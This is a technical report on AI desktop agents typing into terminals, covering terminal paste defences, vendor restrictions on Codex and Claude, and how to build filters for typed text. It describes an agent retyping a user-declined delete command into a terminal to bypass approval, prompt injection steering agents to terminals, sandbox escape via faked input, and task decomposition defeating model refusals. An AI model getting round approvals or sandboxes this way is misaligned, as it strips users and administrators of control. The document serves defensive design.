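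The results of the three studies support the claim that agents sometimes type harmful commands. But none of the studies compared agents whose typing tool blocked newlines or pipes with agents whose tool allowed them, so the results can't show how many of those commands a filter would stop.

The evidence for these causes also varies. The runs with the note, the process command and the swap partition are documented, though they took place on test machines. The meeting notes and installation notes are illustrations of what the software would do. There are also stories, several of them unsourced, about agents that wiped somebody's computer with a stray line of text. Such a story can explain a mechanism, but without a log, a date or a named product, it is not evidence that the event happened.

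### Typing around the command tool's rules

A harmful command does more damage if it also escapes the controls on the agent's command tool. Suppose a user has set the tool to ask for approval before it deletes anything. The agent submits a command to delete an old folder, and the user declines. The task is still unfinished and the screenshot shows a terminal window, so the agent clicks on the window, types the same command and presses Return. This deletes the folder without a second request for approval.

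A model can do this without intending to deceive anyone. It may treat a refusal like any other error, and users often want it to try another method after an error. The agents in BLIND-ACT similarly turned to the terminal when they failed to create the swap partition in the graphical interface, though the obstacle there was an impossible request rather than a rule. The three studies don't measure how often agents get around a refusal this way, because their agents worked through mouse and keyboard actions and had no separate command tool whose approval rules they could evade.

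An agent can also bypass the rules without being refused first. If it is already clicking around the desktop for a task, typing into an open terminal may be a convenient next step. An attacker could also use a prompt injection to direct it there.

The user's terminal may have more power than the command tool. If it is logged in to a remote server, the command runs on that server, and a sandbox on the local machine does not contain it. The terminal may also hold passwords or access keys for online services. If the user has run a command with administrator rights in the last few minutes, many systems will run another without asking for the password again.

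The simplest response is to keep the typing tool out of terminals altogether, as some products do. Another is to require approval for typing as well, but a person who reviews small actions one at a time may miss their combined effect.

Ding and colleagues found that models have this difficulty. They retested Claude 4.5 Sonnet on 43 tasks that it had consistently refused when working alone but not when another model divided the work into small steps. Sonnet failed on 27.9% of the tasks when given the original instructions and on 79.1% when given the list of small steps. A step such as "type username" or a request to press Return looks harmless on its own.

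## What terminals already do about pasted and injected text

People ran unwanted commands by pasting text from web pages long before AI agents existed. Suppose a reader copies `ls notes`, which lists the files in a folder, from a tutorial and pastes it at a shell prompt. If the copied text ends in a newline, the shell may run it before the reader presses Enter.

That is harmless with `ls`, but the clipboard may not contain what the reader saw. A web page can hide extra text in the passage a reader selects, or change the text as the reader copies it. Security researchers call this pastejacking. The hidden text can include a second command and a newline that submits it.

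Terminals now have several defences against this, and some also affect agents. Which ones apply depends on whether the agent's software pastes or types its text.

### Bracketed paste

Bracketed paste lets a shell tell pasted text from typing. It needs support from both the terminal emulator and the shell, and it works like this:

1. When the shell is ready for a command, it sends the terminal emulator a control sequence that requests the mode.
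2. The user pastes two lines of text.
3. The emulator sends a start marker, then the text, then an end marker.
4. The shell puts everything between the markers into its editing buffer. It treats the newlines as part of the text and runs nothing.
5. The user reads the lines and either deletes them or presses Enter, which submits both.
6. The shell turns the mode off before another program takes over the window.

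The last step is necessary because the setting applies to the whole terminal window, and a program that doesn't recognize the markers would treat them as stray input. According to cirw.in, this is also why terminals leave the mode off until a program turns it on.

The feature began as an editing convenience. Dickey (2022), who maintains xterm, traces it to code that Ilya Zakharevich contributed in 2002 for editing shell commands with the mouse. In 2005, Joe Allen, the developer of the text editor JOE, asked for something similar. JOE indented each new line automatically, so pasted source code that was already indented ended up with twice the indentation. With markers, JOE could turn off automatic indentation during a paste.

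Other terminals adopted the mode slowly. According to Dickey's timeline, which dates code changes rather than releases, VTE (the library behind GNOME Terminal) added it in 2009, iTerm2 in 2011, PuTTY in 2012 and Windows Terminal in 2021. Shells were also late. Bash's development version added support in 2014 and zsh's in 2015.

Even then, many bash users had no protection, because bash 4.4, the first release with the feature, left it off unless the user added a line to a configuration file. In 2018, georg.s commented on *A look at terminal emulators, part 1* that zsh held a multi-line paste by default, while bash ran the lines. A user who tried pastejacking examples for *Prevent Pastejacking*, a request for a warning in GNOME Terminal, found the same difference. Newer versions of bash turn the feature on by default.

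Bracketed paste only delays submission. The hidden second command is still in the buffer, and it runs if the user presses Enter without reading it. Bracketed paste also depends on how the receiving program handles the markers, which Dickey calls "nothing more than a clue".

### Why terminals also remove control characters

Markers don't protect programs that don't request them. Koblinger (2015), in *Filter out control chars when pasting*, gave the example of `cat`, a simple program that people sometimes use to inspect a paste before trusting it. If the paste contains a Control-D character, `cat` treats it as the end of input and exits. The shell then receives the rest of the paste and may run it.

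Text editors that run in a terminal have a similar weakness. They treat some control characters as commands, so pasted text could close the editor, and the rest of the text would then go to the shell.

Control characters could also defeat the markers. If the pasted text contained its own end marker, the shell would treat everything after it as typing, including the next newline. Deleting end markers from pastes prevents this, but developers can get the deletion wrong. The terminal emulator kitty had a check that deleted them, but a carefully written paste could still leave a marker behind until Daniel Colascione fixed the check in 2018.

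A more thorough remedy is to remove most control characters from every paste. The end marker begins with the escape character, so removing that character also disables any end marker in the pasted text. Hayaki Saito, another developer, raised the problem of end markers with Dickey in April 2013. Dickey replied that people shouldn't paste into a shell from an unfiltered source, but he suggested a filter to make pasting into text editors safer. He released it eleven days later (Dickey, 2013, *ANN: xterm patch #292*).

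Koblinger added a similar filter to VTE in October 2015, and PuTTY's developers added theirs in March 2018, for version 0.71. Windows Terminal got a filter in February 2021, in the same change that completed its support for bracketed paste.

| Terminal | Filter added | Control characters removed from a paste | Newlines if the program hasn't requested markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| xterm | 2013 | Most, but not tab, newline or carriage return | Pass through |
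| VTE | 2015 | Most, with similar exceptions | Pass through |
| PuTTY | 2018 | Most, with similar exceptions | Pass through |
| Windows Terminal | 2021 | All except whitespace | The terminal asks the user first |

The first three filters let through the newline, the character that submits a command. Koblinger considered newlines when he proposed his filter, but he treated them as a separate and harder problem because people often paste several lines on purpose, and removing newlines would make the terminal less useful. The bracketed paste markers stop a pasted newline from submitting the line, and the filter stops the pasted text from faking the end marker.

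This division probably explains why georg.s disagreed with Antoine Beaupré, who wrote the article georg.s commented on. Beaupré had tested xterm and GNOME Terminal and found that neither protected against pastejacking unless the shell used bracketed paste. In reply, georg.s tested both terminals with pastes that relied on control characters, and the filters worked. Both results make sense if Beaupré's examples needed only a newline, which the filters are designed to allow.

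Tatham (2018), in *Sanitise control characters from paste data by default*, calls PuTTY's filter only "a mild security measure". He explains that it prevents a paste from closing a text editor and reaching the shell, but can't help someone who pastes a destructive command directly at a prompt. According to PuTTY's page on the change (2018), the clipboard may still contain something other than what the user meant to select.

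Filters have also missed some characters. Leadbeater (2023), in *Re: with firefox on X11, any page can pastejack you anytime*, reported that one combination of terminal and shell still ran a pasted command without a key press, because the terminal let through a control character that the shell acted on. He had not tested every combination, but he found that some terminals implemented bracketed paste more correctly than others. According to xterm's *release notes*, Dickey extended xterm's paste filter two days later, adding a category for characters with special meanings in the terminal layer.

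Wilk (2018), in *Re: Terminal Control Chars*, argued that the terminal is a better place to clean pasted text than the browser, where some developers wanted to clean it on copying, because the terminal has information about what is dangerous to the program inside it. It was also more practical, since his computer had a browser, two PDF readers and an office suite that might supply a bad paste, but only one terminal emulator to check. His first argument applies to AI agents too, since the software that prepares an agent's text often has no information about which program will receive it.

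### Asking before a multi-line paste

According to Leadbeater, Windows Terminal asks the user to confirm a paste that contains newlines if bracketed paste is off. When the shell has turned bracketed paste on, the confirmation is unnecessary because the shell will hold the text anyway.

The confirmation appears before the shell receives anything, so it can protect users of a program that doesn't support markers. It also catches accidental pastes. A blog post, *WinTerm Multi-Line Paste Flag Is Helpful*, describes a user who pressed Control-V in Windows Terminal by mistake. The clipboard held several lines of unrelated text, and the warning kept them out of the shell. Those lines would only have produced error messages, but accidentally pasting a page of installation instructions could be more serious.

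Another terminal, rxvt-unicode, prompts the user when pasted text contains any control character, including a newline. The user can paste the text with the control characters removed or paste it unchanged.

These protections slow down ordinary work. Someone who pastes the same ten commands every morning has to confirm the same warning each time and may stop reading it, a form of approval fatigue. iTerm2's developers reduced the number of warnings in version 3.0.14. Royal Apps' *Show Warning On Multiline Paste In Terminal*, a support thread for another program that uses iTerm2's code, explains that the warning then appeared only at a shell prompt, and only if the user had installed an add-on that tells the terminal where prompts are. The user who started the thread wanted the old warnings back.

 

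Some people dislike even bracketed paste, which shows no dialog, because it requires an extra key press. An administrator writing as fomha4 (2025), in *Re: Hardening bracketed paste mode*, switches the mode off in bash's line editor on all the computers he or she manages. The administrator also objects that the mode depends on one program having full control of the terminal. If a remote connection drops, for instance, the remote shell can't turn the mode off, and the next paste may arrive with visible markers around it. None of the hundreds to thousands of people who use these computers has asked for the feature back. That is good evidence that people can work without it, but weaker evidence that they don't need it, since few users would notice a missing protection until a paste went wrong.

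### Apple's protections in macOS 26.4

Apple took a different approach in March 2026, when it released macOS 26.4. Its new paste warning depends on who is pasting and where the text came from, and ignores what the text says. Apple's *Terminal and script protections* lists three conditions, all of which must hold before the warning appears:

- The user hasn't opened Apple's Terminal app in more than 30 days.
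- The system finds no common developer tools, such as Xcode, on the Mac.
- The text comes from a particular kind of app, such as a web browser, Mail, Messages, Preview or a common third-party messaging app.

A grace period also lets new owners paste setup commands without interruption for 24 hours after they first set up the Mac.

MacRumors' *Apple Details Terminal Anti-Scam Warning in macOS* (2026) reports that the macOS Terminal alert is headed "Possible malware, Paste blocked" and warns that scammers often persuade people to paste text into Terminal. The user can still choose "Paste Anyway". Apple didn't explain the alert until June, in *If your Mac blocks a Terminal command paste or script*. Christoffel's *Apple reveals why macOS might block your Terminal prompt* notes that regular Terminal users also seemed to get the alert at first, so Apple may have narrowed the conditions that trigger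 it after the release.

These exemptions address much of the complaint about interruptions, because people who paste commands every day never see the warning. They also remove the warning for many of the people most likely to run a coding agent, because those people have developer tools installed.

A second protection, pasteboard command blocking, covers every terminal emulator on the Mac, including third-party ones. It uses XProtect, macOS's built-in malware scanner. When a user pastes text into a terminal, XProtect follows the resulting process tree (the programs the command starts, the programs those start, and so on). It checks network addresses and similar traces against Apple's Safe Browsing Service, and can block processes that behave like known malware. The alert for these blocks has no "Paste Anyway" button.

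This method avoids some of the difficulty of judging a command by its text. A pasted line may look harmless and then download a second program, which XProtect can monitor as it runs. But XProtect looks for signs of malware, and a mistaken command may have none. If someone pastes `rm names.txt` into the wrong window, the shell deletes the file as usual, and nothing in Apple's description suggests that XProtect would intervene.

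The third protection scans AppleScript, a language Mac users often use for automation. XProtect checks every script that runs, whether it's in a file or only in memory, and blocks any that match a known malicious signature. AppleScript can simulate typing, so XProtect may check scripts from some typing tools, but it doesn't restrict simulated typing itself.

### Defences based on where input came from

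Some older defences deal with simulated input directly. One uses the flag that X11 sets on events that programs send to a particular window with the SendEvent request. By default, xterm discards key presses and mouse clicks that carry this flag. A user can accept them by turning on the `allowSendEvents` setting, but the xterm manual warns that this would create "a very large security hole". Turning it on also automatically disables several other features, such as letting programs change the window's title or font.

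However, the setting does little against an agent's typing tool, because typing at the focused window normally goes through XTEST, which doesn't set the flag.

Programs on Unix-like systems can also fake typing without going through the window system. A program running in a terminal can use the TIOCSTI system call to insert a character into that terminal's input queue, as though the user had typed it. Linux man-pages' *TIOCSTI(2const)* (2026) calls this "faking input".

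The danger arises when programs with different permissions share a terminal. Suppose an administrator starts a program that runs with fewer permissions. The program puts a command and a newline into the terminal's input queue and exits. The administrator's shell then reads the queue and runs the command with the administrator's permissions. A sandboxed program, including an agent's command tool, could escape in the same way if it shares a terminal with a shell outside the sandbox.

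Developers knew about this risk for decades before most systems restricted the call. OpenBSD's developers disabled it in June 2017, so that it only returned an error. They deleted it in June 2018, after removing its remaining uses from their own programs and the third-party software they distribute.

Linux developers were more cautious. Since version 6.2, released in February 2023, administrators have been able to restrict TIOCSTI with a system setting. According to the kernel's description of the option, the call "provides no meaningful real-world utility any more", yet the option allows it by default, and each distribution decides whether to change that. In a reply to *disable CONFIG_LEGACY_TIOCSTI*, Renner Berthing (2023) approved a patch that turned it off for Ubuntu.

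BRLTTY, a program that lets blind people use a computer with a braille device, did rely on the call to simulate key presses on the Linux console. Thibault reported in *TIOCSTI: always enable for CAP_SYS_ADMIN* that the restriction had in effect broken blind users' braille keyboards. His patch exempted programs with a powerful administrative permission, which BRLTTY has, and the kernel's developers adopted it. The restriction still applies to ordinary programs wherever it is on.

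FreeBSD followed in June 2026, when *tty: Add sysctl knob to globally disable TIOCSTI* (Maste, 2026) added a switch to disable the call, but FreeBSD too leaves it available by default.

These restrictions don't affect tmux, which writes to the master end of a pseudo-terminal, or a typing tool that works through the window system.

On macOS, a program needs the user's permission, granted under Accessibility in the privacy settings, before it can control other applications with simulated key presses. This stops an unknown program from quietly typing into a terminal. But an agent that operates the desktop needs this permission to do its job, and the permission isn't limited to particular applications. A user who grants it so that the agent can fill in forms also allows the agent to type in Terminal.

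### Pasting and typing get different protection

A typing tool can enter text by sending key events or by putting the text on the clipboard and sending the paste shortcut. Using the clipboard is faster for long passages and avoids errors with unusual symbols on foreign keyboard layouts, but it overwrites whatever the user had copied.

Suppose an agent enters two lines, `date` and `whoami`, each followed by a newline, into a terminal where bash has bracketed paste turned on. If the tool pastes them from the clipboard, both commands wait at the prompt. If it sends key events, bash runs `date` when the first newline arrives and `whoami` when the second does.

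Key events also bypass the character filters. In 2017, a user asked VTE's developers for an option to paste control characters, partly to automate repetitive key presses in programs without scripting features. Koblinger was reluctant to add one and suggested several alternatives, including xdotool. His advice shows that the filter was never meant to cover simulated typing.

Tmux can also send text as either a paste or typing, and it doesn't need a desktop. Its `paste-buffer` command has an option that puts markers around the text if the program running in tmux has enabled them, while `send-keys` delivers the characters as typing. Whether the shell can recognise the text as a paste therefore depends on how the calling software uses tmux.

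Apple's warning and command blocking also apply to pasted text, and Apple doesn't say that either applies to simulated key presses. The multi-line confirmation on Windows is a paste warning too.

An agent's developers could have it paste long passages instead of typing them. If the shell supports bracketed paste and has it turned on, a stray newline then wouldn't submit anything, which would help with the meeting notes that end up in a terminal by accident. Pasting wouldn't stop the agent from pressing Return in its next action. A confirmation dialog may not stop it either, because an agent that controls the mouse may be able to click the button meant for a person. Developers who want to stop an agent from submitting commands therefore need a control in the agent's own software, such as a filter inside the typing tool or a rule about which applications it may type into.

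## Rules on which applications an agent may type into

A rule about applications depends only on where the text would go. If a terminal has focus, the typing tool blocks everything, whether it is a harmless `date` or a command that wipes a disk. The rule is crude, but because no key reaches the shell, the tool needs no knowledge of shell grammar and doesn't have to account for quotation marks, unfinished lines or history keys.

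### Codex and Claude

On 16 April 2026, OpenAI announced computer use for its coding agent, Codex, in *Codex for almost everything*. The feature lets Codex see, click and type in desktop apps. According to OpenAI's *Computer Use* documentation as of June 2026, Codex can't automate terminal apps or itself, because this "could bypass Codex security policies". It also can't log in as an administrator or approve the system's security prompts.

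*Codex App Computer Use* (2026), a blog post from the day after the launch, already lists the terminal rule. It suggests that OpenAI wanted to stop the agent from using a terminal to start another copy of itself or run commands outside its sandbox, and from approving its own requests in Codex's own window.

Anthropic's version of the rule is slightly older. Ticong (2026), in *Claude Can Now Click, Type, and Work Across Your Desktop*, reported the research preview on 24 March. Claude may look at a terminal and click in it, but may not type. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI*, a guide to the command-line version of its coding agent, Claude Code, contained this rule in June 2026 and still did in October. *Use Claude Code Desktop* adds that the level of access depends on the category of app and that users can't change it.

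| | Codex | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Terminals | No automation | Clicking and scrolling, but no typing or keyboard shortcuts |
| Code editors | Not among the documented exclusions | Same as terminals |
| Browsers | Full use after the user's approval | Viewing only |
| Most other apps | Full use after the user's approval | Full use after the user's approval |
| Approval | Once per app if the user chooses "Always allow" | Once per app in each session |

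When Claude asks to use a terminal or code editor, the request carries the warning "Equivalent to shell access". The warning is reasonable even for an app in which Claude can only click, because many code editors have a button that runs the current project.

Both companies ask users to approve each app rather than each keystroke. *Codex Computer Use on Windows* (2026), a post on the same blog, claims that every action needs the user's approval, but OpenAI says only that Codex asks before using each new app and may ask again before sensitive actions. Once a user chooses "Always allow" for an app, Codex may type a great deal in it without asking. A fixed rule about terminals can therefore block typing that the approvals would let through.

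These descriptions come from the vendors themselves and include no test results. OpenAI has also reorganised its product since June. According to its *Moving to the new ChatGPT desktop app*, the Codex app becomes the ChatGPT app when users update it, and the details of the Codex rule may have changed too.

### From focused window to decision

Neither company describes its check step by step, but such a check has to work roughly as follows. Suppose the agent is about to type a paragraph of meeting notes.

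1. The agent's software asks the operating system which application has focus.
2. It looks up the application's category, such as terminal, browser or text editor.
3. It compares the action with what the category permits. In a terminal, Claude's tiers permit a click and refuse typing.
4. If the action is typing and the category permits it, the software asks again which application has focus, immediately before it sends the first key. It stops if the answer has changed.

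The first step needs a reliable identifier. On a Mac, each app has one, such as `com.apple.Terminal`. The window title is poor evidence because a program running in a terminal can usually change it. A terminal window may also be titled "notes" because the user is in a folder with that name.

At the second step, the software may find an app that isn't on its list, such as a new terminal emulator. Claude's tiers give full control of "everything else" once the user approves the app, so Claude could presumably type into the new emulator if Anthropic's software failed to recognise it as a terminal. Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a service for building business agents, uses an allowlist instead. Microsoft's *Troubleshooting computer use* documents an error for a desktop app that isn't on the list, which users can fix by adding the app in the tool's settings.

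An allowlist handles unknown terminals better, but somebody has to maintain it. This is easy for a company whose agent copies invoices between two programs all day, but harder for someone who wants help with whatever application is open.

If the software refuses the text and returns only "failed", the model may try the same text again or look for another window. An error that names the command tool gives the model a permitted way to continue.

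### When focus moves after the check

Even the second check leaves a short gap before the first key arrives, and it doesn't cover the seconds that a long text takes to type. If the software checks before every character instead, only a character or two should reach the wrong application. But if one of those is a newline and the application is a terminal, it could run a command that the user has typed but not submitted.

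If a later check fails, the software should discard the rest of the text. Holding it until the approved window returns is risky because the cursor may have moved or the user may have edited the document by then.

Another solution is to stop depending on focus. On macOS, a program can post a key event to a particular process, which receives it even if the user has switched to another app. Codex and Claude may both do something similar on Macs. The Decoder's *OpenAI turns Codex into an always-on coding agent that watches your screen* describes Codex typing in the background with its own cursor while the user works in other apps. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*, about the part of the Claude app for general office work, describes Claude working in background windows on macOS 15 and later. Claude leaves the user's keyboard and pointer alone there, and generally waits if the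 user is typing.

On Windows, Codex runs on the active desktop and can't work in the background of the same session, according to an OpenAI notice of 29 May 2026 quoted in The Tech Outlook's *OpenAI rolls out Windows support for Codex’s Computer Use*. A user who clicks on another window could therefore redirect the agent's typing. OpenAI advises users to cancel a task if Codex starts interacting with the wrong window, but a person is unlikely to react before Codex has typed a short line and its newline.

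Products can also make a change of focus less likely. The command-line version of Claude Code hides other apps while Claude controls the screen, then restores them. The terminal in which the user is running Claude Code stays visible, but the software leaves it out of Claude's screenshots so that text in the session doesn't feed back into the model. If the user clicked on that terminal while Claude was typing elsewhere, the next screenshot therefore wouldn't show where the text had gone, and the check before each key would have to catch the mistake.

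OpenWork, another desktop agent, has a mouse and keyboard mode in which it can operate the approved window only while that window is in front. The agent pauses if the user types, moves the mouse or switches to another app.

Codex has a stricter arrangement for Macs that the user has locked and left, which MacRumors' *OpenAI's Codex Can Now Use Your Mac Even When It's Locked* (2026) reported on 22 May. According to OpenAI, Codex unlocks the Mac for the task but covers every display, and it locks the Mac again if it detects local keyboard or pointer input. The main purpose is to keep passers-by out, but this also removes the most common cause of the race, a user clicking somewhere else, though a dialog could still appear.

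### Why both companies send commands to a command tool

An agent that can't type in a terminal still needs to run programs, so both companies give it a command tool. The earlier line `sort names.txt | head > top.txt` shows the difference.

The command tool receives the complete line, so a reviewer can see the redirect and a rule can match it. A sandbox that permits writing only in the project folder stops the shell from creating `top.txt` anywhere else. OpenAI's *Codex Manual* describes an approval mode, which determines when Codex must ask before running a command, and a sandbox mode, which determines which files Codex can reach.

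The model also doesn't have to read the output from a screenshot. Claude Code shrinks a full-screen image on a 16-inch MacBook Pro from 3456 by 2234 pixels to roughly 1372 by 887. At that size, a colon and a semicolon may differ by a pixel or two.

Organisations have a further reason to restrict typing into terminals. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes requirements that administrators set and users can't override, which apply in the desktop app, on the command line and in the code editor extension. OpenAI also records what its agents do, because ordinary security logs don't show why an agent did something. An agent typing into the user's own terminal could get around the administrators' requirements, and the record might contain only some key presses.

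Anthropic ranks the tools by precision, so Claude first tries a direct connection to the service it needs, then Bash for shell commands, then a browser tool, and finally controlling the screen. According to *Use Claude Code Desktop*, the tiers reinforce this order by steering Claude towards the dedicated tool even when it is already using the screen. The ban on typing in terminals therefore exists partly for speed and reliability.

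An agent can use both tools in one task. For example, it might click through a form in an app it is building and then run the project's tests through the command tool. In that case, the sandbox rules apply to the tests but not to the clicks.

### When the category doesn't match the behaviour

The category "terminal" is a proxy for programs that run what people type into them, which are harder to detect than terminals. Many such programs belong to other categories.

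Many code editors have a terminal panel under the text. The operating system reports the same application whether the cursor is in a source file or at the shell prompt, so Anthropic bans typing in the whole editor. An agent that only needs to change source code can still edit the files directly. OpenAI's documentation excludes "terminal apps" and doesn't mention editors, while *Codex Computer Use on Windows* lists code editors among the programs Codex can operate and suggests using their menus to rename things across a large project. Under a ban like Anthropic's, an agent could click through those menus but couldn't type the new name. Software could check which panel has focus instead of which application, but it would depend on each editor to report its panels correctly.

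Web-based consoles put a shell in a browser tab. Cloud companies offer them so that customers can manage servers without installing anything, and a mistake in one can affect a company's live servers. A check on applications treats the tab as part of the browser. Claude's view-only tier blocks its typing tool in browsers, but Claude also has a separate browser tool, which needs its own rules about sites. Codex has a browser tool too, and jxnl.co's *Three Ways Codex Can Use a Computer* (2026) recommends it for sites where the user has signed in. *Codex App Computer Use* warns that an agent using Chrome can operate the user's Amazon cloud console if the user is signed in to it.

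A remote desktop program displays another computer's entire screen and passes keystrokes to it. Even when a terminal has focus on the remote computer, the local system reports only the remote desktop program. The published categories of Codex and Claude don't mention such programs. A careful product could treat them all as terminals, or run the check on the remote computer, where the focused application can be identified.

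Typed commands can do damage outside a shell too. At a database prompt, `DELETE FROM customers;` removes every row from the `customers` table. A rule against typing into terminals blocks this if the prompt runs in a terminal window, but not if the user has a graphical database program, where the same text goes into an ordinary text box and a button or shortcut runs it. According to *Codex Computer Use on Windows*, Codex can operate database tools and administrators' consoles.

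The Run dialog in Windows starts whatever program the user names. It doesn't interpret pipes and redirects as a shell does, but pressing Enter still starts the program. The dialog belongs to Windows Explorer, which also provides the desktop and the file manager. A rule that lets an agent type into Explorer to rename files would therefore also let it type into the Run dialog, unless the rule distinguished between Explorer's windows.

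An action in one app can affect another even if the agent types nothing. Anthropic gives the example of a link in an email, which may open in Chrome even if the user never allowed Claude to use Chrome. Claude's software can keep the Chrome window out of the screenshots but can't stop the link from opening.

The categories also lead to the opposite mistake, because the rule blocks typing into a terminal even when it is running a text editor or displaying a manual page, where most typing is harmless.

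### Users who need an interactive terminal program

The rule doesn't hinder most command-line work, because the command tool can do it. The exceptions are interactive programs, which need input while they run. A debugger pauses a program and waits for the next instruction, and some installers draw menus in the terminal that are navigated with arrow keys. A simple command tool starts such a program, waits for it to finish and eventually times out.

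An agent can often supply a program's input in advance instead of typing it while the program runs. For example, `git commit` opens a text editor and waits for a description of the changes, but `git commit -m "Fix the list"` includes the description in the command. Many installers also accept answers in advance.

OpenAI recommends computer use for reproducing bugs that appear only in a graphical interface. Terminal programs can have similar bugs, which appear only when someone resizes the window or presses an arrow key. These are harder for developers to reproduce with an agent, because Codex can't use the terminal at all and Claude can't press the arrow key there.

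The agent's command tool could run the program in a pseudo-terminal, using a tool such as expect or tmux, and send it keys there. The program then stays inside the command tool's sandbox and needs no desktop window. But approval is weaker, because the person approves the command that starts the session and may never see the keys that follow. The user can also do the interactive part by hand, which is sensible for passwords but doesn't help if the agent was supposed to work overnight.

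A vendor could instead allow typing in selected terminals, such as those on an isolated machine. It could also allow typing in all terminals but check the text and block certain patterns, as the open-source Hermes Agent does.

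## How a filter on typed text works

A filter on typed text checks the text an agent is about to type and where it would go. The filter belongs in the code that carries out the model's requests, because the model can't skip a check that this code makes before sending the keys. Google, for example, leaves developers to write the code that receives and executes each keyboard action.

Some typing tools check almost nothing. Glama's *type_text*, a directory entry for a tool server called claude-linux-mcp, describes a function that confirms the text is a string, sets the delay between keystrokes and hands the text to xdotool. A basic filter would add only a few lines:

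```
decide(request):
    input  = decode(request)            # characters and named keys
    input  = turn every kind of line ending into a newline
    target = window that will receive the input

    if target is known not to run typed commands:
        return PASS

    if input has a newline, or a key that accepts a line:
        return REFUSE("would run a command; use the command tool")
        # some tools ALTER the text here instead

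    if input has  ;  &  |  <  >  `  or  $( :
        return REFER("changes what the line does; ask the user")

    return PASS
```

This version of the filter lets the agent type anything into a form or an ordinary text editor. It treats an unknown window like a terminal. In a terminal, it blocks newlines but refers pipes and redirects to a person for review, because they do nothing until somebody presses Enter. A stricter filter could block all three.

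### Decoding the text and finding the target

The model's text usually reaches the tool as JSON, a data format that writes a newline as a backslash followed by the letter n. A filter that searched the raw request for a newline character would find none. If it searched for the backslash and the n, it would wrongly flag a Windows path such as `C:\notes`. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's framework for testing models, avoids this problem. According to the institute's *Tool Approval*, Inspect converts a call's arguments to the types the tool expects before anyone reviews them.

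Decoding can also damage the text. In *Cursor auto mode unable to pass newline in MCP tool parameter*, a user of the code editor Cursor reports that newlines in a tool's input arrived as the letter n. The same fault would turn `git status` followed by a newline into `git statusn`, which git would reject. A filter should therefore check the text after the last conversion, just before the tool types it.

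The filter next handles line endings. Windows text files usually end each line with a carriage return and a line feed, and bash accepts either character as Enter. If the filter converts both to a newline first, it needs only one rule for line endings.

Filters that look for dangerous phrases need to convert the text further. The safety code of a plugin on LM Studio, an app for running models locally, changes the command to lower case, reduces each stretch of white space to a single space, and removes a leading `sudo`, the command that grants administrator rights. This helps it recognise a phrase despite odd spacing. But it also replaces newlines with spaces, so a filter has to look for newlines before this step or on an unconverted copy.

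Converting the text can also cause false alarms. Chinese text uses a wide semicolon that bash treats as an ordinary character. NFKC, a common Unicode conversion, turns it into the semicolon that separates commands. A filter that searched only the converted text would flag a harmless Chinese sentence that contained one.

A commit message on GitCode describes a failure at the third step, finding the target, in Hermes Agent, an open-source agent from Nous Research. On a computer set to Japanese or Chinese, the model might use the name "Calculator" while the system listed the app under its translated name. When the search found no match, Hermes silently selected the frontmost window, so it could click or type in the wrong app. The developers changed the search to report when it finds no match. A filter should do the same, because otherwise a guess determines which rules apply to the text.

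The Hermes component that sends input already detects iTerm2, Windows Terminal and several other terminals, according to Nous Research's *Computer Use* skill, a set of instructions that Hermes gives its model. The component sends these terminals individual key events because text might otherwise disappear. A filter could use the same detection to apply stricter rules in terminals, though the skill describes the detection only as a way to get text into them.

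### Checking Enter as well as text

An agent can send `git status` in one request and the Return key in another. A filter that checked only text would pass the first request and never examine the second, so the pseudocode decodes both characters and named keys. For bash, it has to recognise Control-J, Control-M and Control-O as well as Return.

UK AISI's sample policy for Inspect's computer tool sends key presses and mouse clicks to a person for approval and automatically approves everything else, including typed text. If the typing action converts newlines into Enter, typed text can submit a command without that person's approval, so the policy also needs a rule for text.

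A tool's options can also add an Enter keypress. Glama's *terminal send* describes a tool that presses Enter after the text unless the model turns this off. The shell then runs the line even if the text contains no newline and the agent doesn't request a keypress separately. A filter for such a tool has to include the effects of these options when it decodes the input.

Return may submit more than the agent's latest text, so the filter could record everything the agent has typed since the last submission and check it all when the agent presses Return. This works in a terminal that only the agent uses, but in a shared terminal the record would omit anything the user had typed.

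A refusal should also cancel the actions meant to follow it. If the model asks to type some text and then press Return, and the filter refuses only the text, the Return submits whatever was already at the prompt. Inspect prevents this for agents that run their own tools. If it rejects one call, it discards every call in the same response and tells the model which one caused the problem. When Inspect runs the tools itself, it handles each call independently, so a developer would need to add this rule.

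### Refusing, deleting, replacing and escaping

A filter that finds a newline could refuse the whole string, delete the newline, replace it with a space, or escape it so that the shell doesn't treat it as Enter. Suppose an agent tries to type these two lines in a terminal:

```
rm draft.txt
cat names.txt
```

The first line deletes an old draft and the second displays a list of names. The table shows what happens if someone presses Enter after the filter responds.

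| Response | Text at the prompt | Result after Enter |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the string | None from the agent | Both files are still there |
| Delete the newline | `rm draft.txtcat names.txt` | `names.txt` is gone and the draft is still there |
| Replace it with a space | `rm draft.txt cat names.txt` | Both files are gone |
| Put a backslash before it | `rm draft.txt\`, then `cat names.txt` on the next line | `names.txt` is gone and the draft is still there |

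All three alterations delete the list that the second command should only have displayed. Deleting the newline joins "draft.txt" and "cat" into the name of a file that doesn't exist. `rm` reports an error for that name, then deletes the list. The backslash has the same effect because it also joins the two lines. Replacing the newline with a space keeps the words apart, but turns the second command into more file names for `rm` to delete.

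Deleting other characters causes similar problems. Without its semicolon, `rm draft.txt; cat names.txt` becomes `rm draft.txt cat names.txt`, which deletes both text files. Removing the pipe and angle bracket from `sort names.txt | head > top.txt` makes `sort` try to read three files called `names.txt`, `head` and `top.txt`.

Escaping would be safer if the filter put the whole text in single quotation marks, as long as the text contained none already. Bash would then treat the entire text as the name of one program and fail to find it. But this would also break every ordinary command with an argument, such as `git status`. The right escape character also differs between bash and cmd, and in a text editor either one would end up in the document.

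Altering text is reasonable where line breaks have little meaning. If an agent enters a two-line postal address in a search box, replacing the newline with a space probably gives the result the user wants. In a terminal, altering text works best when the only newline is at the end. For example, removing the newline after `git status` leaves a complete command at the prompt for a person to read.

The model may assume that a command ran even if the filter removed its newline. In *Antigravity Agent terminal commands fail to execute due to missing "Enter" character*, users of Google's coding platform complain that commands appeared in the terminal but did not run, and they blame the model for leaving out the newline. A filter that silently removed the newline would leave the terminal looking the same, and the users would have no explanation.

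A refusal can include the reason, as in "Not typed: the text contains a newline and the target is a terminal. Use the command tool." Because the filter refuses the text instead of altering it, the log needs only one copy of the text, along with the target and the rule that matched. A later reader doesn't have to work out what an altered command did. The log should mask passwords and access keys, which an agent may also try to type.

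Alterations are harder to audit, but they can be logged. When a reviewer changes a model's call in Inspect, the log includes both the original and the modified version. Without both, an investigator who found `names.txt` missing might blame the model for a command that the filter had created.

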